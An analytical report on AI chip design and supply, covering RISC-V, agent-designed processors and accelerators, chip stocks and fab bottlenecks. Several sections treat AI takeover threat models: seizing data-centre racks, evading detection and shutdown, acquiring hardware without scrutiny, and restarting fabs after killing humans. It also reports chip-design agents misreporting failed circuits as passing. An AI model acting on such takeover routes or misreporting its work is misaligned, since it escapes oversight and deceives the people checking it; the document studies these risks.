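The class took the chip from concept to tape-out in 15 weeks. The students had no experience with Chipyard, an open design framework, or with chip design at this scale, yet they produced test designs in less than four weeks. They could do this because Chipyard generated much of the chip, including its cores. But they also used commercial design software, and Intel donated the manufacturing and packaging. The chip measures 2 by 2 mm, the size of the smallest slots that some services sell on shared masks.

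The result was modest by the standards of commercial AI. NeCTAr runs a language model with 1.7 million weights, and a trillion-weight model would be almost 600,000 times larger. On a large multiplication test, the special engines were about 100 times as fast as the four cores alone. But when Schmulbach and colleagues ran the whole language model, the engines raised its speed only from 1.25 to 1.28 runs per second. The model didn't fit in the chip's own memory, so the engines sat idle most of the time, waiting for data to arrive through a narrow connection. Commercial AI chips need expensive memory and packaging because of this problem, which a free instruction set doesn't solve.

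### Open cores, design software and manufacturing kits

NeCTAr's cores come from a free Berkeley design called Rocket. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras was developing six more open RISC-V processors by 2014, ranging from simple controllers to server chips, and the lowRISC project in Cambridge was working on complete open chips. A free core can save months of design work, but the company that uses it must still test it with everything else on the chip and may have no supplier to call when it fails.

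Free design software exists too. OpenROAD, which began in 2018 with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, automatically turns the code for a chip's logic into a layout, but the layout still has to follow a fab's process design kit.

SkyWater has released an open design kit, SKY130, for its 130 nm process, and GlobalFoundries has released one for a 180 nm process. With OpenROAD and one of these kits, a designer can produce a layout for a simple controller without signing a confidentiality agreement or paying for software. Both processes are far too old for an AI processor that could compete with a GPU.

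Free design kits don't guarantee access to manufacturing either. When Efabless, which organised shared production runs for SKY130 designs, closed in 2025, some customers had to look for another way to get their chips made.

### RISC-V in AI hardware in 2026

RISC-V has spread furthest in parts of a chip that users never use directly. Nvidia announced in 2016 that it would switch to RISC-V for the small cores that handle jobs such as security and power management inside its GPUs. It shipped a billion RISC-V cores in 2024, according to RISC-V International. The GPUs' main arithmetic units still use Nvidia's own instructions.

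Asanović writes in the association's annual report that almost every new AI accelerator project he has seen uses RISC-V. He has an interest in the standard's success, as chief architect at both SiFive and RISC-V International, but large buyers have made similar choices. *Meta Sees Little Risk in RISC-V Custom Accelerators* (RISC-V International, 2023) quotes a Meta engineering director who planned to use RISC-V in the company's next chips for training and running AI. *RISC-V Is Inevitable, State of the Union Keynote Argues* (Valerio, 2026) lists Qualcomm, Nvidia, Google and Alibaba among the other companies adding RISC-V to their products.

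Jon Peddie Research's *SiFive makes the case for RISC-V as the control layer* (2026) reports that Google's data centres use SiFive's X200 processors to manage AI hardware. The processors move data, start operations on the accelerator and do small calculations between those operations. When AI methods change, engineers can update the processor's software, whereas they would have to redesign a fixed control circuit. Jon Peddie Research thinks the quality of SiFive's processor matters much more to customers than the instruction set.

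Arm is still ahead in the main processors of AI servers, and ABI Research's *RISC-V's AI Story Is Moving from Edge Promise to Selective Commercial Proof* finds that RISC-V has yet to break through there. ABI Research sees better prospects for RISC-V in robots, cars and other devices whose makers can design the hardware and software together. Server customers already have a lot of software written for other instruction sets. Li's (2026) *SiFive BigSky brings RISC-V into data centers* reports that SiFive introduced a server in August 2026 on which customers can adapt that software for RISC-V. Existing software might be a weaker obstacle for an AI that could rewrite its own programs for a new processor.

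### Fewer permissions

A company that builds its products around a licensed instruction set can lose the licence. In 2024 Arm sent a termination notice to Qualcomm, which reportedly supplied about 11% of Arm's revenue. eeNews Europe's *ARM versus Qualcomm court case opens* traces the dispute to processor designs that Qualcomm acquired with the start-up Nuvia. Both Qualcomm and Nuvia had licences from Arm, but Nuvia's royalty rate was reportedly many times higher. Qualcomm won a jury trial that December, but a small company might have run out of money long before a verdict. A US judge rejected Arm's remaining claim in September 2025, according to Qualcomm (2025), though Arm's 2026 annual report still listed litigation between the companies as pending.

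No licensor can cancel a company's right to use RISC-V. RISC-V International moved to Switzerland in 2020, partly to keep the standard independent of any one country. A government can still restrict sales of chip design software or finished chips, whatever instruction set the chips use.

RISC-V's designers also left room for new instructions, which the Berkeley students used to connect their sparse-matrix accelerators. Customers who license finished cores from Arm have much less freedom to change them. However, ordinary software won't use the new instructions unless somebody adapts it. If every company added its own instructions, programs could also become harder to move between chips. To limit this problem, RISC-V International has defined a standard set of features, called RVA23, for processors that run operating systems such as Linux.

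Open designs may also help AI systems learn to design chips. Anyone can train a model on Rocket's source code, while Arm's current cores are available only under licence. RISC-V has free simulators, so an AI tool can run a program on its own design and compare the result with a simulator's. An AI agent designed VerCore, a RISC-V processor.

An AI seeking its own hardware could therefore download a RISC-V core and test it on an FPGA without contacting Arm, which would require a contract and might ask what the chip was for. For a simple controller on an old process, it could also finish the layout with free tools. An advanced AI chip would still require commercial software and a confidential manufacturing kit, and in either case the AI would have to find a fab willing to make the chip.

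## How far has AI shortened chip design?

AI systems can now turn a one-page description of a simple processor into a finished layout in less than a day. They have designed parts of AI chips in days or weeks, although engineers have mostly tested these in simulation or on FPGAs. OpenAI credits its models with speeding up the design of Jalapeño, a full-scale AI chip that reached tape-out in nine months, about half the time industry analysts consider fast. But better design tools do little to shorten the manufacturing and testing that follow.

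### A processor in 12 hours

In March 2026 Verkor published an account of an AI agent that designed a complete processor core, VerCore, in 12 hours. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, running software tools, reading the results and choosing its next step. According to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the agent's only instructions were a 219-word document. It specified a 32-bit RISC-V core with a five-stage pipeline, which works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. The core had to run at 1.6 GHz, average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and score as high as possible on CoreMark, a standard speed test for small processors. The agent also had the RISC-V manuals, the free layout software OpenROAD, and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor.

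Design Conductor first wrote a design proposal that described what each stage would do and how the core would handle conflicts, such as an instruction that needs a result before the previous instruction has produced it. A subagent, which is a second session of the model with a narrower task, then reviewed the plans by tracing examples one clock tick at a time. For the multiplier, it reported no critical problems, two major concerns and three minor ones.

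The agent then wrote the code for each block and a test bench, which is a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and checks the outputs. It didn't move on until the block passed. After joining the blocks, it ran the same programs on VerCore and on Spike and compared their registers and use of memory.

One of these comparisons failed because VerCore wrote a number to register 5 when Spike had written to register 2. The agent converted the simulation record into a table and traced the fault to a jump, an instruction that sends the processor to a different part of the program. VerCore had already fetched the instruction after the jump, and executed it when it should have discarded it. The agent wrote a report on the cause, corrected the code and tested it again.

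Once the test programs passed, Design Conductor produced layouts and used the timing reports to find signals that arrived too late. It laid out several versions of the pipeline to find out which was fastest. Verkor ended the run after the agent had used a set amount of computation.

The best version reached 1.48 GHz, a little short of the target, and scored 3261 on CoreMark. Krishna and colleagues compare this with the Celeron SU2300, a budget laptop processor that they date to 2011.

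VerCore exists only as a design. Its layout uses ASAP7, an academic design kit that imitates a 7 nm process but doesn't correspond to any fab's actual process. Manufacturing VerCore would require redoing the physical design for a real process, which would probably change its speed.

The agent also made some elementary mistakes. Hardware code describes circuits that all operate at once, but the agent sometimes read it like ordinary software, and once concluded that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster. It corrected such errors after seeing the timing reports, but this took extra computation. The results also depended heavily on how the agent's instructions were worded. When the document left out the limit of 1.5 ticks per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues therefore think that experienced architects will still have to guide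 it.

A five-stage RISC-V core is also a textbook exercise, and the models behind Design Conductor may have seen many public examples in training. Verkor's team calls this objection "specious", but VerCore is still limited evidence of how the agent would handle unfamiliar designs. *QiMeng* (2025), which describes a Chinese project to automate processor design, lists scarce training data as one of the main obstacles. Public collections of chip designs hold terabytes of data, compared with petabytes of ordinary text. Verkor also has a commercial reason to emphasise the agent's successes, since it offers Design Conductor to customers.

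In *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu, an independent researcher, has since achieved a similar result much more cheaply, using a $200-a-month subscription to Anthropic's Claude and a single desktop computer. Four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes in total and used $9.80 of computation at public prices. The agent designed a simple core and then a five-stage one, and laid out both for SkyWater's real 130 nm process at 100 MHz. It then adapted the five-stage core to ASAP7, where the core reached 1.5 GHz on the first attempt and 1.55 GHz after adjustments.

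All of Hsu's designs passed 40 standard tests, both before and after layout. They are simpler than VerCore, with no multiplier, and he did each run only once. He presents the work as evidence that such tools are widely accessible, and doesn't claim that his method is better than Verkor's. An AI would therefore need very little money to design a small controller of its own.

### An accelerator from a research paper

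In May 2026, Verkor's second system, Design Conductor 2.0, was used for a less familiar task, designing hardware for TurboQuant. Google had announced TurboQuant in March as a method for compressing the data that a language model stores about the text it has already processed. Krishna and colleagues gave their agent the research paper, an existing software version and about a page of instructions. They knew of no existing TurboQuant circuit that the agent could have copied.

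The agent designed VerTQ, an accelerator with 5,129 arithmetic units, in 80 hours. VerTQ sits between a processor and its memory, compresses the stored data by a factor of 4.3, and compares each new piece of text with what came before. It is one component of an AI chip, and the rest of the model's calculations would take place elsewhere. Designing VerTQ took about twelve times as much computation as designing VerCore.

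The agent fitted VerTQ to a large FPGA at 125 MHz, but the tests Krishna and colleagues report were run in simulation. The tests used data from a real language model with 4 billion weights, but the company had too few servers to simulate more than 64 tokens, or a few sentences of text. The team suggests that a server farm or an emulator could test 32,000 tokens. The agent had also been instructed to leave out all error handling, an omission that would be risky in a commercial chip.

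Even so, the agent did work that a senior engineer would usually do. It designed a custom circuit for calculating exponentials, found it too inaccurate for some inputs, and replaced the formula with a better one. When the team changed the speed target after the first version, the agent reorganised large parts of the design. Checking the logic and meeting the timing targets used more computation than any other work, and these tasks also take up most of a human team's effort.

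Krishna and colleagues now describe human review as the major bottleneck, because the agent can produce a large design faster than engineers can read it. The only solution they have found is to think through the main requirements in advance. The agent also sometimes spent 20 minutes re-reading the code to answer a simple question, such as how many arithmetic units the design contained.

The 2026 survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* calls VerTQ the most direct example of agents designing AI hardware. It also finds that researchers have hardly tested such methods on the calculating circuits and memory systems of AI chips.

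Agents' results also depend on the design software that people have already built. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave two AI models eleven design tasks for an FPGA. When the models wrote in C++ and a compiler translated this into logic, their circuits ran 2.3 times as fast as when they wrote the logic directly. In one task, two short commands led the compiler to build a circuit that processed 256 items at once. When the same model wrote the logic directly, its circuit processed 32 at once in one part and 8 in another. Each experiment ran only once, but the difference suggests that an AI cut off from commercial design software would design much slower circuits.

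### Analog circuits and false passes

Digital circuits treat signals as ones and zeros, while analog circuits work with voltages that vary continuously. AI chips need some analog circuits, for example to generate the clock signal. Analog design is difficult to automate because a tiny change in the position of a wire can spoil the circuit.

Yoshioka (2026) reports in *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* that general-purpose AI agents designed several analog blocks for SkyWater's 130 nm process, from a written specification to a checked layout. One was a converter that turns a voltage into an 11-bit number. An agent with notes and floor plans from an earlier human design finished the converter in 18.9 hours without help. A second agent, which had no earlier design and had to build working models of each block first, took 26.8 hours with help from a more capable AI model. A third, with only the specification,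 missed the target despite four hints from people. Another of the blocks, a clock generator, took 52.4 hours.

The agents sometimes reported success when their circuits had failed. The converter needed a signal quality of at least 60 decibels after layout, and the agent with the earlier design first reported 67. It had made a mistake in accounting for interference between wires, and the true figure was below 58. In another case, a circuit passed a standard layout check although some of its wires were not connected to anything.

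A separate AI agent supervised the main experiments, recalculated the results and caught these errors. So reliable checking doesn't always require a person at every step, although people had set the requirements. Without a supervisor, an agent laid out a 13-bit converter in under 29 minutes but missed its own target. It then reported a better figure by correcting the output with a calculation that the chip couldn't perform.

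Yoshioka didn't manufacture any of these circuits, and his simulations left out random differences between transistors, protection against static electricity and integration into a complete chip. He also notes that companies can't send a fab's confidential design kit to an AI model in the cloud, so he tested two models running on local servers, using a commercial 65 nm process. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, passed five of six tasks but failed to repair a faulty power regulator from a description of its symptoms. So an AI running on its own servers might be able to use a confidential kit if it could get one.

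### Tests on real hardware

An FPGA shows whether a design works in a physical circuit, and one project suggests that AI is less reliable at this stage than in simulation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator*, recorded 232 tasks over six months while Claude models helped them build encryption hardware. The models succeeded on 77 to 85% of research, documentation and similar software tasks, but on 50 to 53% of tasks that involved fitting the design to the FPGA and getting the hardware running. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to missing information, because some faults left no trace in any file the models could read. If so, better instruments for detecting faults might help as much as better models.

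A person reviewed everything the models produced, and about half of the edits that the team tracked needed correction. The design also passed the full set of standard tests despite a serious bug. One circuit had to check 256 numbers before accepting a result, but it finished the check before the last one or two arrived from memory. Randomised tests exposed the fault. The team fixed it on the FPGA, but on a custom chip it could have required a re-spin.

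The start-up Architect Labs announced a more ambitious project in August 2026. Two people wrote the specification for an AI accelerator called Redwood, and the company's AI system produced and tested the logic, firmware and drivers in under two weeks. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection". The prototype is a small version that runs language models on an FPGA at 250 MHz. The projection is the company's estimate, based on measurements from the FPGA, that Redwood would outperform a comparable Nvidia chip if Samsung made it on an 8 nm process.

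Pre-manufacture results can also overstate a design's performance if the agents tune it to the tests. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that Frostbite, a processor designed by agents, achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core. According to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026), people chose 25 test programs and let the agents use ten of them for tuning. Downing puts the figure at 3.83 times for the other 15. That advantage is still large, but nobody has measured it on a finished chip.

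A few designs have been manufactured or submitted for manufacture. In 2023, researchers at NYU Tandon designed a small chip in conversation with a language model and had it made through Efabless, although Hsu notes that the model needed extensive human guidance. QiMeng's manufactured processor came from an older automated method that didn't use a language model. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes an AI-assisted student competition whose organisers submitted eleven designs for manufacture on SkyWater's process. Students used a language model to write and revise the logic, and conventional software accepted or rejected each version. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes another small chip, submitted for manufacture in August 2026. AI agents wrote most of its logic directly, and about a third of its storage cells came from circuits generated from machine-checked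 proofs.

These are all far smaller than a commercial AI processor. They show that AI-written logic can pass a fab's layout checks, but they give little evidence about whether a large chip would work the first time.

### Jalapeño's nine months

The best evidence from a large chip comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced custom chip. By the announcement on 24 June, samples were running AI models in the lab at the intended speed and power.

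Futurum Group, which advises technology companies, writes in *Jalapeño in Nine Months* that 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out is fast for this kind of chip, so OpenAI and Broadcom may have saved 9 to 15 months. It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. OpenAI also credits close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. Futurum Group adds that Broadcom had spent years developing the packaging for such chips, and doubts that a company without these advantages could match the schedule.

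According to Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, engineers started hundreds of AI agents to run tests and improve the timing and size of circuits overnight. The agents read the logs, looked for the causes of problems and adjusted the settings of the design software. These agents are much less autonomous than Design Conductor, but they speed up the work that usually takes longest.

The nine months also leave out earlier preparation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-develop 10GW of custom AI chips* reported in October 2025 that the companies had worked together for more than 18 months, so they started by April 2024. OpenAI planned the first deployment for the end of 2026, at least 32 months later. Development took more than nine months, though possibly less than 32, because some of that time may have gone into negotiations, networking equipment or later chips.

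Volume production comes after tape-out, although one line at the top of OpenAI's announcement refers to nine months "from design to production". Working samples still have to pass further tests, the fab has to produce enough good chips, and other companies have to build them into servers. Futurum Group expects a shortage of advanced packaging at TSMC to limit deployment more than design does.

### The time that remains

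Speeding up one part of a project can't reduce the total below the time that the other parts take. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who applied it to computers that split a task among several processors. For a chip, it gives:

new total = unchanged time + (design time / speed-up)

Suppose a chip takes 24 months, with 15 for design and verification and nine for masks, fabrication, packaging and testing. If AI makes design and verification five times as fast, they take three months and the total falls to 12. Even if AI reduced them to zero, the other nine months would limit the overall speedup to about 2.7 times.

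Real schedules give a similar result. Mohit Gupta of TYLsemi allows 12 to 15 months before tape-out and six to seven months afterwards. Verkor's team puts the time to tape-out for the most complex chips at 18 to 36 months and predicts that agents will cut that to between three and six months. The table adds Gupta's six to seven months after tape-out to Verkor's figures, on the assumption that the stages don't overlap.

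| Case | Months before tape-out | Months after tape-out | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Gupta's schedule | 12–15 | 6–7 | 18–22 |
| Complex chip today, Krishna and colleagues | 18–36 | 6–7 | 24–43 |
| Complex chip with agents, Krishna and colleagues | 3–6 | 6–7 | 9–13 |
| Instant design | 0 | 6–7 | 6–7 |
| Instant design, one full re-spin | 0 | 12–14 | 12–14 |

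If Verkor's prediction comes true, design will become six times as fast, but the whole process of producing a chip will become only about three times as fast. Design may already take only about half of Jalapeño's total time. Its samples were working in June, six months before the planned deployment, and even a quick fab would have needed about two months to make them. The work after tape-out would therefore take roughly eight months, compared with nine before it.

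Design and verification take up about two-thirds of the lead time on Gupta's schedule. Most of this is cognitive work, which AI can speed up, but part of it is waiting for computers. Verkor couldn't run longer tests on VerTQ without more servers. Architect Labs says it can revise, test and redeploy a design within 48 hours, except when it has to wait for commercial software to process the whole chip. An AI with plenty of computing power could run many of these jobs in parallel, but a single long simulation would still take time.

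The remaining third is mostly physical work at the fab and in the test lab. AI might diagnose faults in the first samples more quickly, but Park and colleagues' results suggest that current models are least reliable at this task.

Better verification could save more time than faster design, because most projects need at least one re-spin and each full re-spin repeats the physical work.

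## Does an AI need new chips, and could it make them itself?

An AI would not need new chips to attempt a takeover. The GPUs companies have already installed can run any model that fits in their memory. By the end of 2025, the newest of them could have run about 14 million copies of a large model, even if each copy was working from a book's worth of text. Replacing those chips without the present industry would be much harder, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced parts. An AI without their employees would probably need years to restart production, although it could make do with older and much slower chips.

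### The world's stock of AI chips

The best estimates come from *AI Chip Sales* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. It adds up the chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because some chips are much faster than others, Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents. The H100 is the Nvidia GPU that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many calculations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s.

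Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of a world total of about 20 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's count for July 2026, in which just over 60 very large data centres, some of them unfinished, had a combined capacity of 12 million H100-equivalents. That was about 27% of the world's AI computing power, which implies that the total had grown to about 44 million.

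Sales figures give a similar number. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so about 13 million H100-equivalents were added that year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions are growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, companies would add 33 million in 2026 and finish the year with just over 50 million.

These totals are rough. Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips mostly span a factor of two. Epoch counts chips when they are delivered, which can be months before anyone switches them on, and doesn't subtract retired ones. It also leaves out smaller manufacturers.

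Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. By location, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### How many copies of a model could run

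A data centre doesn't need a separate set of weights for every task. Each time its chips read the weights from memory, they can use them for hundreds of tasks at once. The number that matters for a takeover is how many tasks the AI can work on simultaneously, so "copy" here means one continuous stream of output:

copies = number of racks × output per rack / output one copy needs

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights, running on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. It reports that by the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, each with 72 chips. Together these made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

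With fairly short requests, a GB200 rack can produce about 400,000 tokens, or fragments of words, each second. Epoch AI assumes a user wants at least 35 tokens a second, roughly ten times as fast as people talk. One rack could therefore run about 11,400 copies at that speed.

The number falls steeply when each copy has more text to process, because the chips must reread a stored record of that text for every new token. The table divides Epoch AI's estimates for all 48,000 racks by 35, then applies its growth rate of 3.4 times a year.

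| Text each copy works from | Total output per second | Copies, end of 2025 | Copies, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | 571 million | 1.9 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | 171 million | 583 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | 14 million | 49 million |

The bottom row is probably the most relevant, because an AI agent on a long project has a lot to keep track of. Fourteen million copies is about half the number of the world's software engineers, which Epoch AI puts at 30 million, and the copies would work around the clock. The last column may be too low, because Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents has recently grown faster than 3.4 times a year.

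These figures leave out the other 60% of the world's computing power. But the strongest models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6, and a model that needed ten times as much computation would have had only 1.4 million copies at the end of 2025.

An AI could also do a lot with a small share of the chips. Even in the bottom row, one rack runs about 300 copies, so a hundred racks, about 0.2% of those in the calculation, would run 30,000. That would be a large staff for breaking into computer systems or running a fraud.

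### What custom chips would add

Custom chips can make each copy of an AI cheaper to run, and an AI that could make its own would no longer depend on Nvidia or Google. These advantages matter to an AI that wants to grow for years or to survive without people. They help little with a first move, because GPUs can do the same calculations without the wait for new chips. People are also adding to the stock of GPUs faster than any new chipmaker could.

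Better software would also let the same chips run more copies. One common technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks the guesses in one pass, which takes less time than writing the tokens one by one. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Its figure of 400,000 tokens a second already includes the technique and allows for delays and wasted capacity. Without those losses, the same rack would produce more than 600,000.

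Cotra expects a population of AIs to grow this way at first. In Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that they could fit more copies on their existing hardware by training smaller models to imitate themselves or by making their code more efficient. Eventually they would run out of such improvements and need more machines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that one source of gains is nearly exhausted, because AI developers have already cut the numbers in their calculations from 32 bits to 8 or 4, roughly doubling a chip's speed with each halving.

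### Who can switch the chips off

The companies that own the data centers can cut power to the chips, and they may not need the AI developer's agreement. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic 1.2 million. Both rent almost all of their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. If either developer lost control of a model, the cloud provider could shut it down, and a government could order the provider to do so.

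People would also notice if an AI seized a large share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens from large models is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, so there is little idle capacity. The AI would have to take chips that serve paying customers, who would notice almost at once that their service had stopped.

A smaller theft would be harder to detect. The owner of a data centre can easily switch off a hundred racks, but first has to work out which job, among those of its thousands of customers, belongs to the AI. It could switch off everything, but that would do enormous harm to its own business and its customers, so it would probably hesitate if it had only a suspicion.

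Governments also lose track of chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. If the middle estimate of 660,000 is right and the chips perform in proportion to their rated speed, they could run more than a million copies of Kimi K2.6, each with 128,000 tokens of context. The smugglers were people with companies and warehouses, and an AI would need help from people like them.

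The off switch is therefore a serious obstacle to an AI that has revealed itself and still relies on other people's data centres. It offers much less protection against an AI that nobody has noticed or whose owners want to keep it running.

### From quartz to a packaged chip

An AI that had killed or lost its human suppliers would have to run the whole supply chain itself once its existing chips wore out.

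The chain starts with quartz, which refineries turn into extremely pure silicon. Furnaces melt the silicon and draw it out as a single crystal, and saws slice the crystal into wafers. At the fab, a lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, add new material and polish it flat, and the wafer then returns to the lithography machine for the next layer. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory by stacking memory chips so that the processor can read them quickly. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor and the memory into a single part.

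| Stage | Companies at the leading edge |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML |
| Processor fabs | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, Intel, Samsung, ASE |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest layers of a chip, and one of these machines weighs 165 tons. TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI processors, mostly in Taiwan, but it has competitors. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC.

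Each of these companies has hundreds of suppliers of its own. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, found it hard to see where the chip industry ended and the rest of the economy began, since somebody also has to mine ores and run transport. She suggested that companies have a strong incentive to automate a fab, but perhaps not every workshop that makes a valve for one. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots would do most of these jobs, much as a single language model can now write code, write essays and answer history questions without separate training for each.

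### The cost of a fab and the queue for the existing ones

SpaceX plans to build a chip plant in Texas called Terafab. A company filing cited by Lapedus in *Foundryecosystem Report* puts the cost at $55 billion for the first phases and $119 billion if SpaceX builds the rest. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, TSMC said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and its customers were still asking for more.

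Building a fab also takes years. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in the last quarter of 2024, four and a half years later. TSMC was the most experienced chipmaker and could buy every machine it needed from existing suppliers. An AI that had to build the machines as well would need much longer.

A company that wants chips sooner has to use somebody else's fab, and the best ones are full. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Foundry Capacity Is Limiting Who Competes At Leading Edge Nodes* (April 2026), Pratyush Kamal of Siemens EDA says his first question about a new design is whether he can reserve enough wafers at TSMC, and that he probably can't. Apple and Nvidia can afford to buy the capacity in advance. Getting a finished design into the latest process can take 6 to 12 months or longer.

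Gupta allows six to seven months for fabrication and testing, so if the two delays didn't overlap, an AI that designed a perfect chip today would wait 12 to 19 months for working copies. It would also need an identity that TSMC would accept as a customer's, and a lot of money to outbid other customers. Memory is scarce too. In December 2025, a Micron executive said the gap between supply and demand was the largest he had seen in 25 years.

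The shortage hurts a secretive AI more than one that has gained influence over a big chip buyer, because the buyer would already have a place in the queue.

### If every chip worker vanished

Lee doubts that an AI could take over running the existing fabs, even if it had them to itself. In his debate with Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity could well take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI Impacts notes that other organisations have found this kind of expertise hard to copy.

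Cotra replies that she expects companies to have trained AI systems on this work before any takeover, because automating it would be profitable. She also thinks future AIs may be able to learn unfamiliar work quickly by reading textbooks and improving through trial and error.

Her first reply depends on how much of the work companies automate, and when. Modern fabs have already automated many routine jobs. Overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes each box. Yet TSMC employs more than 80,000 people. Many of them repair machines, adjust processes and find out why a batch has gone wrong. The knowledge in Lee's example comes from this kind of work.

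Lee wasn't sure that replacing fab workers would pay. A fab would save on salaries, but it wouldn't produce many more chips unless a lack of workers was limiting its output. Collier disagreed, pointing out that a shortage of trained workers comes up whenever Americans discuss bringing chip production home. Cotra's argument is mainly about expansion. AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helped it open fabs faster would be worth a great deal. The shortages support this argument. Lee accepted that more fabs would be profitable, and said he didn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

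Another difficulty with her first reply is that fabs guard their data closely. Kamal says they don't even tell customers how many defects their processes produce, so customers employ people with doctorates to guess. An AI trained on TSMC's records would most likely belong to TSMC. A different AI would have to steal that model, copy its training data or persuade it to cooperate.

Attempts to move chip production to new countries are the best evidence of how hard the knowledge is to transfer. TSMC delayed its Arizona fab in 2023, citing a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to train local staff. By January 2025, it reported that the fab produced about the same proportion of working chips as its fabs in Taiwan. So newcomers can learn the work in a few years with experienced people beside them, but this case doesn't show how long they would need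 on their own.

Japan's Rapidus, founded in 2022, has had help from IBM with its 2 nm process, but SemiWiki still places it years behind TSMC in mass production. China's situation is almost the reverse of Lee's thought experiment, because it has plenty of engineers but can't buy the best machines. IFP, an American think tank, argues that export controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese companies from producing AI chips at scale. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that one of Huawei's data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of the largest in the United States. An AI that inherited the world's fabs would start with the machines China lacks, but they would wear out unless it could also maintain and replace them, as ASML does now.

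Trial and error, Cotra's other route, would be slow in a fab. Each wafer takes eight to twelve weeks to process, so an AI could complete only about four to six full cycles a year. It could run many experiments in parallel and take measurements after each step, which would help a lot with faults that show up early, but some faults appear only when the finished chip runs.

Lee's thought experiment is too harsh in one way, since the fabs' computers would still hold machine settings, sensor readings and repair records. It is also too generous, because it leaves the rest of humanity alive, with billions of workers and a working economy, and an AI that had killed everyone would have neither. "Decades" is a guess, and a very capable AI with good robots might need much less time. But the Arizona fab took more than four years even with every advantage, so a restart within months seems very unlikely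 unless companies had already automated most of the work.

### Falling back on older chips

An AI that couldn't make the newest chips could try making older ones. The Hoover Institution reports that less than 5% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2019 was for leading-edge processes, those below 10 nm. Older processes don't need extreme ultraviolet light, so ASML is not the only possible supplier of their lithography machines. Communications of the ACM points out that companies can still build very powerful products with these older processes.

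Epoch AI's sales data show how much less powerful such chips would be. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has about 0.32 times the performance of an H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910B about 0.35 times. The H100 cost six times as much as the P100, from 2016, and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so one H100 did the work of, very roughly, a hundred P100s.

The last column of the table uses the earlier estimate of 14 million copies, each working from 128,000 tokens, running on 40% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1.8 copies per H100-equivalent in use.

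| Chip | Process | Speed (H100 = 1) | Electricity for the same work (H100 = 1) | Chips needed per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 nm | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ascend 910B | 7 nm | 0.35 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
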